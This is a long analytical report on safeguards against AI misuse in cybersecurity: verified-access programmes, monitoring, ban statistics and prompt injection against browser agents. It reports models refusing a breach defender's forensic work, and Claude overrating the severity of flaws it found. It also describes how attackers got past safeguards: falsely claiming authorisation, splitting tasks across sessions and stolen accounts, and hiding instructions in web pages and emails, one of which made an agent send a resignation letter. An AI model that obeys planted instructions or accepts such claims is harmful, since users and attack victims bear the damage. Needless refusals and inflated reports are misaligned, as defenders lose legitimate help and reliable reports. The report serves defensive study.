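Talos found that attackers usually just told the model "I'm allowed to do this". Some said they owned the equipment, and others said the task was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

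One user asked for software that floods a target with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network. The model finished the basic tool before it raised any objection, and by then the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. In another log, a model called a bulk email scheme "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up for the service. The user replied that the recipients were former members, and the model withdrew its objection without checking. A third attacker saved a claim of authorisation in the model's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session.

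These logs show that a simple lie can be enough to get a model's help, but not how often. Talos gives no overall refusal rate, and attackers careless enough to expose their logs may not be typical. Models sometimes refused to continue without a link to a bug bounty programme or a written description of the authorised work. One attacker who met resistance switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

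Rejecting every unproven claim of legitimate work would also block people who are telling the truth. Talos also found logs from someone who appeared to be a legitimate researcher, working from a real bug bounty's list of permitted targets. In May, The Spokesman-Review ran a New York Times article, *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, that describes the same dilemma. The security firm LayerX had told Anthropic that Claude would attack a network if the user called the attack a penetration test. Weeks later the loophole was still open, and closing it could also have stopped companies from testing their own defences.

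Safeguards can also block legitimate work. According to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, the AI platform Hugging Face was dealing with a breach in July 2026 when its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data. The model couldn't verify that the user was a defender. Even if a user provides a contract on request, a model can't verify that it is genuine, so such claims need identity checks outside the conversation.

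### Dividing the work

Hephaestus, an attack toolkit that Talos examined, divides an intrusion among more than a dozen specialised AI agents. No agent receives the full objective, and their instructions avoid openly hostile language. The toolkit's operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

The September threat report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

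In another case, an employee of a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft orders for goods with military uses. Anthropic says such work is particularly hard to detect because each request seems "individually mundane".

Attackers can also spread a project over several accounts, including other people's. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some attackers in the Talos study appeared to be using compromised business accounts. Anthropic found that one group of extortionists used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks, and that a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so their requests appeared under the names of legitimate customers.

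A company's own records can't show what a user obtained from another company. In May, Anthropic investigated an unauthorised platform for biologists that used a competitor's more permissive model for prompts that Claude would refuse.

### Linking requests together

Monitoring can recover some of the missing context if the company keeps records, which is one purpose of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this helps. They first gave nine models the same harmful projects in three ways. The models produced at least half of the required components in 18.7% of trials when one request contained every step, 26% when the steps came in turn within one conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session. Splitting the work made little difference for some models.

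The researchers then compared three ways of detecting attacks in 336 scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks. Their system, Magnet, keeps a list of the components each user has obtained and raises an alarm when the list covers enough of a known attack. It found 75%. A simpler detector, which looked at each user's 20 most suspicious messages together, found 72%, so most of the improvement came from combining a user's sessions rather than from Magnet's method. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) had also found that keeping context across a user's requests works better than judging each one alone.

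About 95% of the alarms from all three detectors were correct, but the test set was balanced between attacks and harmless use, so that share would be much lower on a real service. Magnet works only for attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and only if the attacker stays on one account.

For *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a system that spreads a hacking task across several accounts. An ordinary monitor caught its attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds. The researchers also built a monitor that groups similar conversations from different users. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews the conversations together.

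| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Linked across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Linked across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The linked monitor is better, but its error rate would be a problem on a large service, because refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations means about 15,000 mistakes per million. A company could instead use the alarms to choose conversations for closer review, but that would be slower.

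Brown and colleagues also measured time to detection, the number of turns an attacker completes before the monitor flags a harmful one. If the monitor misses a campaign, they count all its turns. By this measure, the monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier when it linked accounts. The researchers say their monitor doesn't solve the problem, since a determined attacker can still disguise the pieces well enough to complete part of the task.

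Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when attackers can keep retrying from accounts a company can't connect, the company needs further measures to stop them without blocking many honest users. Examples include reliable links between identities or a cost for opening new accounts.

### What a count of bans leaves out

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It banned 690,000 in the same months of 2025 and 1.1 million in the second half of 2024. The more than 16-fold increase from a year earlier doesn't show that Anthropic had become 16 times better at catching dangerous users.

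The total includes accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country, and Anthropic publishes no breakdown. One offender can also account for thousands of bans. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, then switched to a second set when Anthropic closed the first.

Nobody knows how many abusive accounts Anthropic missed. Ten thousand correct bans would be an excellent result if there were 11,000 abusive accounts, but a poor one if there were 200,000. A company could estimate the share it catches by having testers simulate misuse without telling its reviewers which accounts are tests. If the reviewers caught 60 of 100 simulated cases, the detection rate for attackers like the testers would probably be between 50% and 70%.

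Bans also cost attackers little if they can return quickly. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind the biology platform in May, the operator was back within days. For someone who always returns,

share of time with access = time to detection ÷ (time to detection + time to return).

The figures below are invented, but they show how the number of bans can mislead.

| Time to detection | Time to return | Bans per year | Share of the year with access |
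|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 3 days | 15 | 88% |
| 2 days | 3 days | 73 | 40% |
| 2 days | 12 hours | 146 | 80% |

Bans rise from the first row to the second because the company detects abuse faster. They double from the second row to the third because the attacker returns faster, and the attacker's access also doubles. If a company published only its ban counts, it would appear to be improving both times.

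Even two days can be too long. In one intrusion Anthropic describes, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. To judge monitoring, outsiders would therefore need to know what attackers achieved before the ban. Anthropic reports this for some cases. For instance, the political hacker with the stolen keys got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. But Anthropic doesn't publish totals, typical detection times or the share of banned users who return.

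Appeals give limited evidence of how often Anthropic bans users by mistake. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans in early 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them, or about 11%. In late 2024 it reversed about 4% of appealed bans. The increase could mean more wrongful bans or more generous reviews, and the figures leave out honest users who never appeal.

Detailed case data have a similar weakness. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year ending March 2026. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample can't represent all attackers, or even all those Anthropic caught.

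### How bans and disclosure raise attackers' costs

Anthropic spokesperson Paruul Maheshwary defended the company's layers of protection in the New York Times article, saying, "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." The espionage case partly supports this. The attackers got past Claude's refusals, but Anthropic detected them through monitoring and ended their access. Without monitoring, they could have gone on to attack more targets.

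Bans also make attackers spend time and money on new accounts, payment methods and ways to hide their location. Each investigation can reveal patterns that help the company recognise the same people when they return. Anthropic says it used what it learned from the espionage campaign to improve its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Sharing information can help stop misuse that one company's bans can't. Anthropic removed an account that was producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. When it found a network of fake dating apps that used several companies' models, it told the other companies, which could then act against accounts that Anthropic couldn't see. Potential victims can also learn what to look for from published cases.

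The September report has some evidence that strong safeguards push attackers towards weaker tools. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu did all the work on Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked it on the stronger ones.

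Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos. This may mean their safeguards and restricted access kept attackers away. But the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, so it can't rule out attackers who used Fable for work that looked legitimate and were never caught.

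## Programmes for verified users, and models anyone can download

A classifier can't tell from a request whether its sender has permission to attack the target. AI companies have therefore set up programmes that verify users' identities and then remove some of the blocks for them. They also use these programmes to give defenders the strongest models first, so they can fix software before attackers get similar tools.

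### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, and partners it had chosen, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June it announced an expansion to about 200 organisations, and 9to5Mac (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were among the new members. Security professionals could apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models.

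In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | The same for power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
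| Main checks | Photo ID or business registration, description of the work | Also proof of security expertise, staff background checks, controlled devices | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Glasswing's existing members moved to Specialized Access. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every tier, and it does not relax the biology safeguards at any of them. It keeps members' data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

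Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes Anthropic's comparison of the tiers, in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten simulated multi-stage attacks five times. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 (68%) succeeded. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the success rate with no safeguards as 67.6%.

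Someone who stole a Defense Access account would therefore still find it hard to run a whole intrusion, at least without a jailbreak. On a Red Team account, the classifiers would block little except the most destructive actions, such as deploying ransomware. Protection at that tier depends almost entirely on choosing the right members and monitoring what they do.

Anthropic also offers Mythos in a form that users can't prompt. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through its Claude Security product. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model for an exploit. Security companies can build Mythos into their own products in the same way. An attacker could still learn something from a list of flaws, but would have to write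 the exploits with another model. Mythos 5's largest advantage over Opus 4.8 was in writing exploits.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks, then added higher tiers for people who could show they were defenders. OpenAI calls Trusted Access the "governance model" for Daybreak, its cyber defence programme.

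OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* set out three levels of access in June. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders had the same model with fewer blocks on work such as analysing malware and checking that fixes work. A smaller group had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorised penetration testing, and faced stronger verification and account controls. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI may ask about their security work and the systems they plan to use, and considers how much they could help other defenders. These criteria are less specific than Anthropic's lists of certificates and security controls.

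OpenAI relies more visibly on contracts. Under its terms, a company is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials, may not share them, and loses the usual limits on its liability. The company must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. A separate government tier covers only approved government missions and protected infrastructure. Members are still subject to data retention and other safeguards. OpenAI says it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

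### What an identity check can stop

Verification works best against people who depend on anonymity. The attackers in Cisco Talos's logs typed that they had permission, at no risk to themselves. Someone who has shown a passport and taken a live selfie can be traced after making the same claim, and will find it harder to return after a ban. That should deter casual misuse, and it gives investigators somewhere to start.

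But an identity check can't show that the target of a particular test has agreed to it. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The teams confirm this when they apply, before most of those tests exist.

Criminals can also steal an approved account. Anthropic requires members to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will not allow long-lived keys. Under the seven-day rule, the extortionists who used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks would have had to steal a new one each week.

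Insiders and contractors are harder to stop, because they have passed the checks. The risk grows with the number of people who have access. If each person has a chance q of misusing or leaking it in a year, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)^n,

where n is the number of people. Suppose q is one in a thousand, an invented figure. A 25-person team then has a 2.5% chance of a leak in a year and a 75-person team about 7%. If 200 organisations each had 25 users, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. Limits on team size therefore reduce the risk from any one member, but a large programme has to assume that somebody will leak access and be ready to find and close the account.

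Approvals can be lax too. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have many of the required security controls, a weaker check than inspection. A two-day decision helps a defender during an incident but leaves little time to examine a well-prepared false application. The companies could measure this weakness by having investigators submit false applications and publishing how many were approved.

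### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The best-documented failure of restricted access involved Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises the report. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from its knowledge of Anthropic's earlier practices, which came partly from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup.

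The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the contractor's credentials, and used the model to build simple websites rather than carry out cyberattacks. According to Bloomberg, the group still had access when the report appeared. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) notes that the group got the model before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency.

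Anthropic has confirmed less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* quotes it as having no evidence that the access extended any further. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, mentions three people, but that number comes from public reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

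David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez, without offering evidence, that if a random online forum had got in, China had too. There is better evidence that contractors were a weak point. Checks on Glasswing's partners would not have stopped this group, because it got in through someone a vendor had already approved. If Bloomberg's account is right, nobody ended the access for two weeks, so monitoring failed as well. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group copied the model's parameters, so Anthropic could still shut the group out.

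### Buying time for repairs

*Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update from Anthropic, argued that many developers would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. Hackers could then find and exploit flaws much more cheaply. If the makers of important software got Mythos Preview first, they could repair those flaws before hackers exploited them.

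For this to work, defenders have to finish several steps before attackers catch up:

time left to install repairs = attackers' delay − time to find and confirm the flaw − time to write the repair.

Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers get a similar model 120 days after defenders do. If defenders need 60 days to find and confirm a flaw and another 90 to repair it, attackers have the model 30 days before the repair is ready. If attackers get the model after 210 days instead, users have 60 days to install the repair before then.

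Installing patches quickly matters because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Organisations that are slow to update may therefore be in more danger just after a patch is released than before.

The head start over other hosted models was short. In UK AISI's tests that spring, GPT-5.5 performed roughly as well as Mythos in simulated attacks. In early June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. About a week later it began selling Fable 5. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both had safeguards, so attackers didn't get the full capability, but from then on the head start depended on those safeguards as well as on restricted access.

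### What Glasswing found and what developers fixed

Glasswing's partners found many software flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. By October, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found from April to July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500. Over 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The partner figures come from only 33 reports, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* says Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

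Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the flaws found. That percentage is rough because one patch may fix several flaws.

Outsiders can check the open-source work more closely because Anthropic publishes a running count of reports and repairs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recorded the May figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
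|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers doubled the share of reported flaws they had fixed, but the number still unfixed tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check.

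VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, with just 15 added since September. Poireault (2026) reported the same total in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this total differs from the figure of 629. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair.

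The trend also looks different on the second count. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, so the total rose by 208 in about two months, not by 15. VulnCheck's comparison of repairs with all 37,966 findings also makes the repair rate look low, because maintainers had never heard of most of them. But even on the more favourable figures, seven in eight reported flaws have no known repair.

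Bruce Schneier reached a similar judgement in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that developers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, because publishing them would help attackers. In May it had already published coded fingerprints of its findings, which let outsiders check later that it has not altered the findings, and it releases the details once a flaw's disclosure deadline has passed.

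### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

People have to check what the model finds. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94.2% as real, but only 1,862 of those had reached maintainers. The 94.2% slightly overstates the model's success. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

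Claude also tends to overstate the severity of its findings. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Volunteers have to work out which of the reports marked urgent really are, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

In October Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for projects. The reports arrive sooner because they are sent without human review, but maintainers then have to check them. The evidence on their quality is mixed. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers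 free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a broader check in which professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 suitable for reporting, 11 real but already known, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much of the internet, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

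Companies repair code faster when they own it. In three weeks, Claude Security's customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November with help from the restricted model. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a shortage of staff limited repairs more than a lack of access to the best model did.

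VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that the programme is working, since it exists to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### When the model can be downloaded

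An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Almost none of the safeguards on a hosted model apply to it. The developer's classifiers run on the developer's computers, so they can't block requests to a copy running elsewhere. If the developer supplies a classifier with the model, the user can leave it off. Users don't have to open an account or prove their identity, and the developer has no logs to review. Only refusal training is part of the model itself, and users can remove it by retraining the model. If the developer discovers a problem after release, it can't recall the copies the way Anthropic recalled Fable 5.

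A head start therefore lasts at most until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model it tested was four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber tasks. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive roughly between early August and early November 2026. Schneier assumes a lag of less than a year, which would put it before April 2027.

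If the latest of UK AISI's dates is right, the open-source part of the head start ended with about 12% of reported flaws repaired. The estimate could easily be wrong for Mythos because it is an average over tests of many skills. An open-weight model could match Mythos at finding flaws long before it matches it at writing exploits. Attackers also may not find the same flaws that defenders did.

Substitutes already exist for simpler work. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Amazon's test code, and one attacker in the Talos logs switched to an uncensored model. Restricting access to Mythos doesn't prevent attacks that these models can already carry out. It protects only against harder attacks, and only until models like these can carry those out too.

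### How distillation could shorten the lead

A developer that is behind can catch up faster by distillation. It sends the stronger model many tasks, collects the solutions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need to steal the stronger model's parameters or work out how the original developer taught the skill. If it then publishes the new model, anyone can use the copied skill without the original's safeguards.

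Alibaba's alleged use of thousands of fraudulent accounts shows how large a distillation effort can be. Zhipu, which publishes the open-weight GLM models, reportedly gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to less protected models, which suggests that safeguards can slow distillation. Zhipu could still learn from those models, but presumably not the skills that only Fable had.

Both accounts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. But the reasoning also applies to verified accounts. A Red Team account that meets no blocks would be an excellent source of training data, so retaining logs and limiting users protects the developer's lead over competitors as well as potential victims. Products that return only a patch are much less useful to a copier because they don't reveal how the model would attack.

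### Who gets the protection

Critics object that these programmes favour the powerful. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* describes the fear that a few rich organisations will get the best models while everyone else gets weaker ones. It also suggests that a shortage of computing power influenced the limited release at least as much as safety did. That is plausible, since a company short of chips has reason to ration the model that needs the most computing power, but Gizmodo offers no direct evidence of Anthropic's motives.

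The objection was strongest in April, when most of the founding partners were very large American companies. Anthropic answers that billions of people use these companies' software, so a fix at Microsoft or Apple also protects people who will never have access to Mythos. Starting with those companies probably protected more people than giving the same number of places to small firms would have, and a small group is also less likely to leak.

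The answer works less well for organisations that run their own or unusual software, such as a regional hospital or a water utility. Repairing somebody else's code doesn't help them, and they may be slow to install the repairs they do receive. Three security organisations wrote in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI. If the least prepared defenders get the tools last, the programme leaves attackers easy targets, which is a security problem as well as unfair.

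Anthropic now lets independent researchers with a paid subscription and a passport apply for Defense Access, and it has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. Individuals still can't get Red Team Access, and to qualify, small testing firms need at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, recent evidence of their work and the same security controls as a large bank.

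National differences are harder to remove. The US government takes part in every review for Specialized Access, even when a foreign electric utility wants to test its own grid at that level. The June order that cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly such access can end.

There is a good case for restricting access to models that can write exploits, because few people need that ability and one leaked account could lead to serious harm. The case is weaker for finding and repairing flaws, because many more defenders need that help and similar tools are already spreading. Products like Claude Security can give a hospital or a small company repairs without giving it an attack tool, but they won't help much unless someone there has time to install the repairs.

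## Attacks hidden in what an AI agent reads

Verification programmes guard against dishonest users, but an AI agent can also do harm when its user is honest. An agent is a model that browses the web, sends email or runs software on someone's behalf, and it can follow instructions that a third party has planted in the material it reads. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

Suppose someone asks a browser agent to summarise a web page with a bread recipe. The page's owner has added an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI assistant to look up the user's next calendar appointment and enter it in a form on another site. The user can't see the instruction, but the agent reads it with the recipe. A language model receives the request and the page as one stream of text, with no reliable sign of who wrote which part. If it treats the hidden instruction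 as part of the job, the agent sends the appointment to the page's owner and still gives the user a good summary.

Checking the user's passport would not have helped, since the user is the victim. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company, so the company has nobody to ban. A misuse classifier probably wouldn't flag anything either, because looking up an appointment and filling in a form are ordinary tasks.

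Browser agents are especially exposed. Anthropic says this is because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry hidden instructions, and because a hijacked browser agent can do a great deal. *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a real case similar to the recipe example. The security firm Trail of Bits showed that when a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise a page, the page's owner could make the browser send private information from the user's Gmail to the owner's server.

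### What OpenAI and Anthropic claimed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent (Fortune, 2025). In December, OpenAI conceded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It promised to make attacks more difficult and costly.

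OpenAI trained a language model to attack Atlas. The attacking model drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's full reasoning and revises the draft. In one attack, a planted email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks of this kind and gave all Atlas users the new version. OpenAI's post gives no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, so readers can't tell how much the retraining helped. By August 2026 OpenAI had announced that it was retiring Atlas, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*.

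Anthropic published attack success rates from the start. In its August 2025 pilot of a Claude extension for the Chrome browser, new safeguards cut the rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, which Willison (2025) still called "catastrophic". In November, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards. Most of that improvement came from the safeguards around the model, since attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 7.6% of the time with the pilot's safeguards.

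The strongest claim came with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. No attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on, a result that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted with OpenAI's admission. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 3.7% without the safeguards. The safeguards are probes that look for injections in what Claude reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions before Claude takes them.

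Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but with so few scenarios the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A few weeks later, at the Black Hat security conference, the firm Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers and extensions, including Claude's extension. Instructions planted in calendar invitations, emails or social media posts led Claude to send phishing emails without the user's knowledge and to log in to accounts using one-time passcodes sent by email. SC Media doesn't identify the model behind the extension, so the demonstration doesn't refute the figure for Opus 5. It does show that people who design their own attacks can find some that a company's scenarios don't cover. Google was the only one of the five companies to patch everything Zenity reported. The others replied that they couldn't reproduce some flaws, already knew of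 them or didn't think them worth fixing.

### How many attempts a rate allows

An attack rate means little without the number of attempts behind it, and the companies count attempts differently.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Anthropic's browser test, with safeguards | 100 per scenario, each counted separately | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
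| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Controlling a computer through its screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Anthropic's newer browser test, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's later benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Gray Swan's later benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
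| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's later benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The first four rows describe the same model. Anthropic's 1.4% is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded must be at least as high and could be much higher. Gray Swan reported this second kind of figure, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows how steeply it rises with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, attackers would have succeeded in almost every scenario by the hundredth attempt. They didn't, so some scenarios evidently resist whatever the attacker tries.

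The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic tells users of its Chrome extension that the rate is below 0.08%, on a test that combines techniques already known to work. These figures can all be true, but a buyer who sees only the 0.08% figure will think the agent is far safer than one who sees the 31.5% figure.

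OpenAI has published less. For GPT-5.5 it gave a single score, covering known attacks that arrive through connected services such as email. The agent resisted 96.3% of them, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. In October, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks typed directly into the conversation and 97.13% of those hidden in outside content. The second figure is the relevant one for an agent, and at that rate about one attack in 35 worked. Anthropic's September model, Mythos 5.1, was the company's most robust to date on an external injection benchmark. GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November and, as with refusals, the earlier models' scores may not carry over to them.

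Even a very low success rate can produce many victims, because every agent that visits a planted page is exposed to it. If 100,000 agents (an invented number) read a page and 0.08% of them obey it, the attacker gets 80 victims. Attackers can also test a page first. The security firm Guardio intercepted the Comet browser's running commentary on what it found suspicious, and used it to revise a fake website until the browser accepted it, which took under four minutes. A page refined this way should work on everyone who uses the same agent.

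### The retest of twelve defences

The companies defend against injection mostly by training the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads and by running detectors that look for such instructions and block them or warn the model. Both lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but how much depends on who is attacking.

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a retest of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included special wording around untrusted text, extra training and separate detectors. Most of their inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers designed attacks around each defence, as a real attacker would, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human red-teamers. These attacks got past most of the twelve defences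 more than 90% of the time.

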